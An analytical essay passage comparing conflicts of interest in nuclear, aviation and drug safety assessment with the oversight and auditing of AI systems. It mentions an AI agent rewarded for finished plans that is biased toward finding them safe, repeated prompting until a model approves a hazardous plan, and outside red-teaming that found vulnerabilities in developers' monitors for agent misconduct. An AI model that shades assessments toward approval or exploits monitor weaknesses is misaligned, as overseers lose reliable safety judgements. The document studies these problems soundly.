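The second condition is always easier to meet. If x = 0.3, the single agent needs a reward of about 8.3K for each change of level, and each advocate needs about 4.8K. On average, the laboratory pays 3.5K to the single agent and 2K to the two advocates together. If x is 0.5 or more, no reward of this kind will make the single agent do both searches.

An AI agent rewarded for finished plans already has a reason to argue for going ahead. Based on the model, adding an opponent that is rewarded when the laboratory accepts a well-founded warning seems more effective than telling the agent to be balanced. The biosafety committee can then decide between them without having to trust either one's motives.

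This argument depends on evidence that the committee can check. A language model can invent a reference or exaggerate a remote danger, and an advocate for containment has a reason to do both. The committee would need time to verify the evidence and would have to give no credit for claims that fail. Opposed incentives also do not make up for missing knowledge.

Another assumption of the model is that nobody can directly reward the search for evidence. That is often true of people, but developers can test an AI agent on proposals with known hazards and reward it for finding evidence on both sides. A single assessor trained this way might do as well as two advocates, at least on the kinds of hazard that appear in its training. The case for an opponent is stronger when hazards are unfamiliar, because nobody knows the correct answers to train the assessor on.

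## Nuclear power, aviation and medicines: when producers assess their own safety

Conflicts of interest in safety assessment arose long before AI. In the United States, Congress broke up a nuclear agency that both promoted and regulated reactors, while the aviation regulator still lets manufacturers' employees do some of its work. The medicines regulator is separate from the drug companies but relies mostly on data that they supply. AI is now used in all three fields, and in two of them both regulators and applicants use it.

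### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to help start a commercial nuclear industry and regulate its safety. The two jobs soon conflicted over Fermi 1, a reactor planned for Michigan. The AEC's safety advisers had concerns about the reactor, but the AEC withheld their report from the state's governor and from the congressional committee on atomic energy. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the ground-breaking ceremony while the licence application was still under review. The AEC eventually issued a conditional construction permit, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced reactors.

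By the early 1970s, critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. An official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, describes two disputes that damaged the AEC's reputation. The first was over the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core after a leak. Hearings on them took 135 days and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about its standards. The second began when the AEC announced plans to store radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine without thoroughly studying the rock and groundwater. The state geologist and other scientists objected, and they turned out to be right. The Kansas case is better evidence of poor judgement, because experts can disagree about a standard without anyone being biased.

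In 1971 the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the agency would now act mainly as a referee. But it still both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics continued to attack this dual role.

Safety was only one reason for the split. After the oil embargo of 1973–74, President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, and presumably license them faster. Both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate the two jobs, according to another NRC history. President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and two new agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation, and the other agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over research and development.

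#### What the split changed

Before the split, the AEC's regulatory staff worked for an organisation whose leaders could put development first. Afterwards, the NRC had the final word on safety, but it inherited the AEC's beliefs about how accidents happen.

One of those beliefs proved wrong in 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The AEC, the NRC and the industry had all assumed that a reactor would most likely lose its cooling water through a break in a large pipe. Instead, a valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. In terms of the approval threshold from the first section, the split had corrected the regulator's stake in the outcome but not its estimate of the danger.

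The NRC then set up an office to study data from operating plants and stationed at least two of its own inspectors at each site. These steps gave the NRC information that did not depend on what a plant's owner chose to report.

Nobody can know whether an undivided AEC would have done worse. An opinion article in Public Utilities Fortnightly argues that there is no evidence the AEC regulated less than scrupulously, and that the NRC has put "a tight tourniquet around new reactor designs". Fermi 1 and the Kansas mine count against the first claim, although the AEC's regulatory staff did impose many requirements over the industry's protests. The second claim is more plausible, because a regulator that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity has a reason to be too strict. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, recounts five decades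 of attempts to reform the NRC.

The latest attempt is an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. The NRC says the order tells it to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for licensing decisions. Deadlines can prevent pointless delay, but they give the assessor a reason to stop looking for problems, and they make time-saving tools much more attractive.

### AI that drafts reactor safety documents

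In July 2025, the Idaho National Laboratory (2025), which belongs to the Department of Energy, announced that it would work with Microsoft on AI to streamline nuclear licensing applications. Nextgov's *Idaho National Lab teams up with Microsoft to improve nuclear permitting reviews* (2025) reports that, according to the laboratory, the tool would also help staff review reactor developers' reports faster. The same software could therefore help to write a safety document and to check it, although the laboratory said the software would not replace human evaluation.

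In February 2026, the laboratory published a test in which the tool wrote the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*). The tool uses separate AI agents for research, writing and review, and in this test it ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

The most worrying error concerned the containment building, which is meant to keep radioactive material in after an accident. The design document limits its leakage to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second at a set pressure, but the tool gave the limit as 10,500. An inspector who relied on that figure could pass a building that leaks almost twice the permitted amount. None of the source documents supported the number, and the tool's review agent did not keep it out of the finished text. Two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude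 Sonnet 4.6, gave the correct limit.

The tool also described an emergency cooling system that the reactor did not have. It gave a power of 600 megawatts in a chapter about a test facility that can take reactors of up to 20 megawatts. When the researchers loosened the setting that controls how closely a source must match the question, the tool included backup equipment that is common in nuclear plants but not clearly supported by the project's documents. Invented safety features are particularly dangerous in a document like this because they make a plant look safer than it is.

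Nuclear safety specialists who reviewed the chapter still estimated that starting from it would save about half the writing time, though nobody timed the work. The draft would probably have been better if the researchers had asked specialists to help write the prompts and if a feature for checking the whole document had been working.

The Department of Energy (2026) reported in March that a second tool, Everstar's Gordian, had turned an existing safety analysis into a 208-page section of a licence application in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. Gordian also listed information that the application would need but the source documents lacked. An expert who reviewed the result considered it about as good as a normal first draft, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026).

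Gordian checks its own work, but it has sometimes confused a safety limit with a normal operating range. Suppose a reactor usually runs at up to 700°C and must never exceed 900°C. If the document gives 900°C as the top of the normal range, operators could follow every written rule and still run the reactor with no safety margin.

The team next plans to add a reviewing agent that will compare AI-written documents with the NRC's guidance. This should catch missing sections. But if engineers revise each draft until the agent passes it, its approval will be weak evidence that the draft is free of errors neither tool detects.

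#### The regulator's own use of AI

The NRC introduced its first internal AI tool, SimplifAI, in 2025. For 2026, it planned to use AI in licensing, inspections and the initial check of whether an application is ready for review, and to try out AI agents. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that Basia Sall, the agency's deputy chief AI officer, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening reviews. Reviews could be shorter because staff spend less time searching for documents or because they examine them less closely, and the number of months saved does not show which.

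The NRC is also relying more on the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's promotional work. The department sponsors advanced reactors, authorises demonstration projects and helps to develop the AI that writes their safety documents. In October 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use analyses and test data from these projects, and from military ones, when they apply for commercial licences. The NRC will still evaluate each proposal independently, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), and applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

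Reusing test data makes sense, since building a second reactor to measure the same temperatures would be wasteful. Analyses need more caution because they contain judgements, such as which accidents are worth considering. If one AI tool helped write the original analysis and another converts it into a licence application, a mistake like the doubled leak rate could reach the NRC after a government department has already approved it.

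#### The dispute over AI in licensing

Developers argue that slow paperwork holds back safe reactors, and that specialists should work on hard problems instead of formatting. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, projects that one AI system could cut review time by 65% and labour by up to 77%. These figures come from a presentation promoting the system. The better argument for such tools may be that they can compare thousands of pages and find contradictions between documents, which tired people do badly.

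The critics include Guerra and Khlaaf, safety engineers who wrote a report for the AI Now Institute in November 2025. They argue that licensing is meant to make the people responsible for a reactor understand and control its risks, and that the document is a by-product. A company that generates the text can produce the document without gaining that understanding. They also expect reviewers to trust fluent text too readily, and think that checking it properly could take longer than writing it.

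Some of their evidence on accuracy, such as GPT-4o's low scores on factual questions, is out of date, and newer models got the leak rate right. But the argument about understanding would apply even to a model that made no mistakes, much as it does when a scientist lets a model write her spill plan. The Idaho team mentions as an advantage that its tool's users were not nuclear safety specialists, but Guerra and Khlaaf would regard that as the problem.

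Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, looked for research on whether language models are fit to write or judge the case that a system is safe. According to Guerra and Khlaaf's summary, the two NASA researchers found no good evidence that the models can do this, and no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise it. The NASA researchers warn that automation may set those people up to fail. The Idaho test starts to address whether the models are fit for the work, but the lack of research on supervisors is still the more important gap. A useful experiment would plant errors such as the doubled leak rate in both human and AI drafts, and compare how many errors reviewers find in each.

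### Delegated aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to confirm that an aircraft design meets the safety rules before airlines can fly it. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, it lets a unit inside the manufacturer do part of this work by examining designs or issuing certificates on its behalf. Members of the unit are supposed to exercise their judgement for the FAA, but their salaries and careers depend on the manufacturer. The encyclopaedia article *Organization Designation Authorization* quotes a complaint that Boeing had wide latitude to choose which of its own engineers would approve its work.

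The argument for delegation is that it supplies expertise the regulator lacks. An engineer who has spent five years on a flight-control system knows far more about it than an official who first reads about it in an application. The government would struggle to hire enough people with that knowledge, and those it hired would gradually lose it once they stopped designing aircraft. Delegating routine checks also gives FAA staff more time for anything new or dangerous.

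#### The 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators found that new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, contributed to both.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) then examined how the FAA had certified the aircraft. Its February 2021 report found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, and its guidance on adding new technology to an existing aircraft was inadequate. This led to a "significant misunderstanding" of the software, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The OIG made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all.

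These findings weaken the defence of delegation without refuting it. Boeing had the expertise, but too little of it reached the FAA. A regulator also needs some expertise of its own to decide what it can safely delegate. If the FAA does not realise that a piece of software is dangerous, it has no reason to keep that review for itself.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The Act gave the FAA a say over which of the manufacturers' employees act on its behalf, prohibited managers from interfering with those employees' work, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. It let manufacturers continue assessing their own aircraft for the FAA but tried to make that arrangement safer.

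In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, according to the Department of Transportation OIG (2024). The failure was in production, not design approval, so it does not directly test the certification reforms. But a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee cites continued reports of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff. These came from the inspector general, a whistleblower report by the committee and an expert panel created by the 2020 Act.

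The inspector general wanted the FAA to set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before it got back any powers it had lost, such as issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA agreed to set the criteria by September 30, 2025. In May of that year, it renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years, and later in the year it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates. The FAA said this would let its inspectors spend more time watching critical stages of assembly and checking that employees can report problems without retaliation. That may well be a better use of their time. However, the criteria cannot guide a decision to trust the producer if they are set after it is made.

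#### What AI could change

In a plan for AI safety quoted by Graydon and Lehman, the FAA envisages certification documents being generated automatically. This is attractive because the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. But the main argument for delegation is that the people who sign know the aircraft from having worked on it. If a model writes the safety assessment and an authorised Boeing engineer only reads it, the FAA accepts the engineer's conflict of interest and gets less first-hand knowledge in return.

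### AI in the review of medicines

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States runs the trials itself and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In June 2025, the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. According to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025), staff use it to summarise reports of side effects and to review plans for clinical trials, and the FDA does not train it on the confidential data that companies submit.

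Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said that one reviewer now did in six minutes with an AI model what used to take two or three days. Officials who spoke anonymously to Regulatory Focus (2025) had mixed opinions, and one said that the model's public data ended in April 2024. Early versions also invented studies. Six minutes is long enough to read a summary but not to check it against the trial data, so the faster review is an improvement only if someone still does that check.

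The FDA's AI system, Elsa, switched from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, a change that *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026) describes as sudden. According to *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (Chew and Yang, 2026), the switch followed a presidential order in February 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the FDA might also add OpenAI's ChatGPT. The vendor therefore changed for reasons unrelated to how well either model reviews medicines.

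#### When applicant and reviewer use the same model

Drug companies also use AI to write, summarise and analyse material for the FDA, and the law firm Hogan Lovells advises them to manage that use carefully. An applicant and the FDA could therefore rely on the same model, though there is no documented case of this affecting a review.

Suppose a company asks Gemini to summarise a trial, and the summary treats six cases of liver damage as unrelated. An FDA reviewer then asks Elsa whether the submission has any worrying patterns. If Elsa sees only the summary, it may also treat the cases as unrelated, for the same reasons. Using a different vendor's model would reduce this risk somewhat, but models from different vendors make many of the same mistakes. It would help more if the reviewer or Elsa looked for patterns in the individual patients' records before reading the company's account.

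The switch to Gemini also shows that this kind of independence is unstable, because a company can gain or lose it without changing anything. A company that had been using Gemini, perhaps to differ from the FDA, now had the same model as its reviewer, while a company using Claude no longer did.

Outsiders can't judge how likely such an overlap is because they know too little about how the FDA uses AI. An expert named Fakhouri told BioPharma Dive that the agency should explain more, partly because applicants could then add labels and information that help both the reviewer and the AI assistant. But explaining more would also let an applicant test ten versions of a summary on the same model and submit the one that produces the most reassuring answer. The FDA could avoid most of this problem by publishing the tasks it gives Elsa but not the exact instructions.

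### How far the comparison with people goes

These cases resemble AI most closely in their incentives. The AEC wanted a successful industry, and Boeing's delegated engineers work for a company that wants its aircraft approved. An AI agent rewarded for finished plans is under similar pressure to find the work safe. The pressure does not depend on bad intentions in any of these cases.

Safety assessors also need sources of information other than the producer's own account. The FAA misunderstood MCAS because it relied on Boeing's explanation of the system, and a biosafety committee that reads only an AI agent's application depends on the agent in the same way. After Three Mile Island, the NRC got its own inspectors and operating data. A laboratory could do the equivalent by giving the assessor direct access to its strain records and instrument logs.

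Testers can measure an AI's bias by repeating the same judgement under different conditions, which they can rarely do with people. The case against the AEC, for example, rests on a few disputes and on general reasons for distrusting dual roles. A model can also judge its own plan in a fresh context, with no memory of having written it, which an engineer assessing their own aircraft design cannot do. Regulators could therefore base some rules for AI on measured bias. However, the measurements apply only to the version tested, so a switch like the FDA's makes them obsolete immediately.

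Boeing's engineers differ in experience and temperament, so one may notice what another missed. If a thousand laboratories use copies of one AI model to assess hazards, a gap in the model's knowledge affects them all at once. Correcting the model fixes the gap everywhere, which is much faster than retraining a thousand safety officers, but someone has to discover the gap first.

A manager who wants a lenient verdict from an engineer has to pressure someone who can resign, complain to the FAA or talk to a Senate committee, but with a model the manager can just ask again. Sinha Roy and colleagues note that AI output varies even when the prompt is identical. If a model wrongly approves a hazardous plan one time in ten, and its answers vary independently, ten attempts will produce at least one approval with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A laboratory therefore has to record every attempt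 somewhere the person asking cannot delete the refusals.

Finally, a model cannot be held liable, because it has no licence to lose and no money to pay a fine. The threat of punishment has to fall on the company that sells it, the organisation that uses it or the person who signs the form. That threat improves safety only if those people can tell when the model is wrong. An engineer who signs a 208-page document a day after a model wrote it can be punished if it turns out to be false, but may not have understood it well enough to prevent an accident.

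## Independent audits of AI systems and their developers

An independent audit is done by an outside party whose pay, access and conclusions the producer does not control. Few audits of any kind meet this standard, because companies usually choose and pay their auditors, even in financial accounting. AI developers have mostly done the same. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in India.

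### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires an audit firm, which is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the factory no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

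The old system already had safeguards. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system, which made four changes:

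1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

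If the colleges picked readings independently, an auditor who invented five of them had about a two-in-three chance of having at least one re-checked (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at factories still under the old system, where 29% of audit readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of these were just under the limit, presumably because the regulator would then pay less attention to them. Under the new system, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%. The researchers could rule out that the new system had only attracted more honest audit firms, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one.

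Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories cut it most. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. It could close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off. The audits therefore reduced pollution with the help of a regulator that acted on them.

#### Which changes deserve the credit

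The experiment supports the package as a whole, but it can't show how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got the random assignment, central payment, higher fee and re-checks together. Accuracy pay started a year later. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that it helped separately, but that evidence doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

They also argue that the parts of the package depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect a generous fee and still take a bribe. Re-checks would do little if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. And a randomly assigned auditor who is paid too little cannot afford to take the readings. This argument is theoretical, but it is a good reason not to copy only the cheapest part of the package.

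Re-checks like these are harder to do for AI. An engineering college could measure the same chimney as the auditor, with the same equipment, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might undermine human control. Cotra also worries that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it. Some biological questions are easier to re-check. If an AI agent sets containment levels, outside specialists could reassess a random fifth of its proposals, much as the colleges did with the auditors' measurements.

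The experiment suggests judging any audit by who selects the auditor and who pays. For audits of AI developers, it also matters what access the auditor gets, who may publish the findings, and who can stop the work.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from the nonprofit METR had started to receive this access and would publish its results.

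The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Two reviews from that autumn show the difference between a veto and a right to redact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known it existed.

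For a second review, published in November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers would at least know about an important gap, but someone still has to judge which gaps are important. After an earlier project with several companies, METR acknowledged that this judgment had been subjective and that some interesting supporting details had been left out without an explicit note.

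Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence. An evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence because it is funded by donations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on Anthropic operationally for this project, since the company supplies the equipment, workspace and access.

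Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the industry and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to decline the job under the rules for accountants.

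The objection about social ties is fair but hard to act on. Few people understand the most advanced models, and many of them know each other, so a strict rule could exclude many of the available experts. The objection about authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but AI developers, unlike banks, can remove the people evaluating them.

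### Accenture and SecureBio

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm. On September 18, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would attack Claude models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

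Anthropic will pay for the work directly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company acknowledges that the money should come from a pooled or government source but says that neither exists yet. Anthropic cannot create a government fund on its own, but it could pay into a common fund with other developers and let someone else choose the evaluators. The Gujarat researchers raised their own pool, which needed roughly $150,000 a year for about 160 audits. An AI fund would cost far more than that, but the present arrangement also does.

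Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it helps businesses and governments adopt AI. This could make it a better evaluator in one respect, because it knows how customers use the models and is harmed when they fail. But a harsh public report on Claude could embarrass Accenture in front of clients who took its advice.

Accenture is unlikely to depend on Anthropic for its survival. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Faculty's managers might depend on the contract much more, and they will decide how to word the findings. By the accountants' standard of independence in appearance, a reasonable outsider would have doubts.

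The third evaluator, SecureBio, specialises in biosecurity. Its Virology Capabilities Test is among the three most common benchmarks in developers' assessments of biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Epoch AI found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

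A shared test lets outsiders compare models from different developers, but anything it leaves out may be missing from several companies' assessments at once. The test measures what a model knows about viruses, so a model could score very well and still understate the hazard in an experiment it had just proposed. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports deal with sabotage, misalignment and automated research, and don't cover that problem either.

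### Reviews that disagreed with the developer

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's accounts of its own models since at least October 2025, the date of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its clearest disagreement concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

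METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about internal use of the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

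METR still agreed that the risk was very low, although it rejected the developer's argument for that conclusion. Its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields. The weakness of the argument matters because a developer can reuse it for its next model, when the conclusion may no longer be true.

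In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the report's conclusion inadequately supported after examining changes Anthropic had prepared. METR published both versions of its review and recommended the original version to readers, which kept Anthropic's revision from hiding the first report's errors. But the reviews came out in May, about three months after Opus 4.6, too late to affect its release.

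Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 went through a similar process. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version and a revised version it received on March 3, and expected the public document to change accordingly.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its production software. This had made its AI research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company seemed less confident in that rating than before, because models now did too well on its best tests for the results to be informative.

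METR examined extensive non-public data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company that sets a threshold, measures its own progress towards it and decides when it has been crossed is assessing itself at each stage. METR could publicly challenge Anthropic's decision about whether the threshold had been crossed, but could not overrule it.

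### Auditors that use the company's models

Evaluators of AI also use AI. Accenture's staff use Claude Code. The companies that METR assesses have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

Free use of a model is a form of compensation, even though METR is funded mainly by donations. If METR published a harsh report, it could lose a useful tool as well as access to the next model. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to reduce such conflicts and discloses any that remain. It also admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced how it designed the project. Such admissions help readers decide how far to trust a report, but they don't remove the pressure to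 soften it.

The other risk is a shared mistake. If an evaluator asks Claude to search transcripts for misconduct by Claude, the search has the weaknesses of any judge from the same model family. A conflict-of-interest policy may not cover this, because nobody gains from the mistake. The evaluator could report which model did which part of the work, repeat a sample with another developer's model, and have people read some of the transcripts that neither model flagged. The human review matters most, because the second model may have missed the same cases.

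### OpenAI and other developers

METR also works with Anthropic's competitors. METR's *Updates* lists an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its 2026 release. It also lists recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments with its open-weight gpt-oss models, and what OpenAI did in response.

In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for detecting misconduct by agents inside the company. They found a number of new vulnerabilities. In March, a METR employee had found several in Anthropic's equivalent system, also in three weeks. These results are perhaps the most persuasive evidence for giving outsiders access, because the companies had every reason to want their monitoring to work and one or two outsiders still found vulnerabilities in it.

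Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot risk assessment in early 2026. METR sent them the public report a week before publication but did not ask for their approval. It had offered participants a "silent exit", a way to leave the pilot without publicity.

That offer may have made companies more willing to join, but it could also make the published results look too good. If ten companies take part, three get bad results and two of those three leave, the public sees one bad result among eight companies, or 12.5%, when the true share was 30%. Outsiders can't correct for this because they aren't told when a company leaves.

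#### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

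Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since the agreement includes outside audits. But a company that promises to find a partner for these audits still chooses which one, and nobody can force it to keep a voluntary promise. Until the government makes the accord binding, companies will have the same incentives as they did under Gujarat's old system, but with no regulator overseeing them.

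Anthropic and OpenAI were already expanding their work with outside evaluators when NPR published *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), which reported doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. Funding and random assignment could make evaluators much more independent, but they would not establish what to measure, so an evaluator with no financial ties could still run a test that misses the danger.

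### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to reduce any serious risks they find. The Act does not require an outsider to do the evaluation.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily and use to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Its safety chapter calls for qualified, independent outside evaluators in addition to the company's own tests. The two main exceptions are for a developer whose model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, and for a developer that searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The second exception is realistic while there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny might not search very hard.

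The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand the access needed for the evaluation. It has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2, 2026. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can restrict it or have it withdrawn from the European market. This resembles the Gujarat arrangement more closely than anything the developers have set up themselves, because the developer doesn't choose the evaluator or decide what happens after the evaluation.

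California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

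New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach after amendments in 2026. Like California's law, it requires developers to explain their use of outside assessors but does not require them to hire any. Disclosure can still put pressure on a company whose competitors all use outside assessors, but only if customers, investors or officials care about what is disclosed.

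### The five tests applied

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Access | Who may publish | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory | Three scheduled visits a year | Auditor reports to the regulator | Regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | Central fund | The same, plus surprise re-checks | Auditor reports to the regulator | Regulator |
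| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, with equipment from Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | METR, subject to redactions | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Not settled | Anthropic |
| Evaluation by the European Commission | Commission | Public funds | Whatever it can justify demanding | Commission | Commission, within the EU market |

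Anthropic selected both METR and Accenture. METR does better on payment and publication, and both have better access than most regulators get. An evaluator who can talk to staff and watch a model during training may notice problems that a finished report would leave out, so failing other tests is not enough reason to dismiss the arrangement.

Neither evaluator can stop a release, but this may be less of a defect than it seems. Gujarat's auditors couldn't close a factory either, but they reported to someone who could. An auditor with the power to stop work could become too strict, like the blame-averse assessor in the first section, so it makes more sense to give that power to a separate authority that receives the audit. Developers in the United States have no such authority above them, so an unfavourable report influences them mainly by embarrassing them.

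### When a test guides the training

A developer usually runs the same safety tests on many versions of a model and fixes whatever fails. This is a good way to improve the model, but it makes the final pass less informative, because the developer would not have released a version that failed.

Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. A pass on the first attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Now suppose that the model fails, and the developer makes a change that alters its test result at random without making it any safer. If the developer may repeat this until the model passes, up to *n* attempts in all, a pass multiplies the odds by

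(1 − 0.1ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

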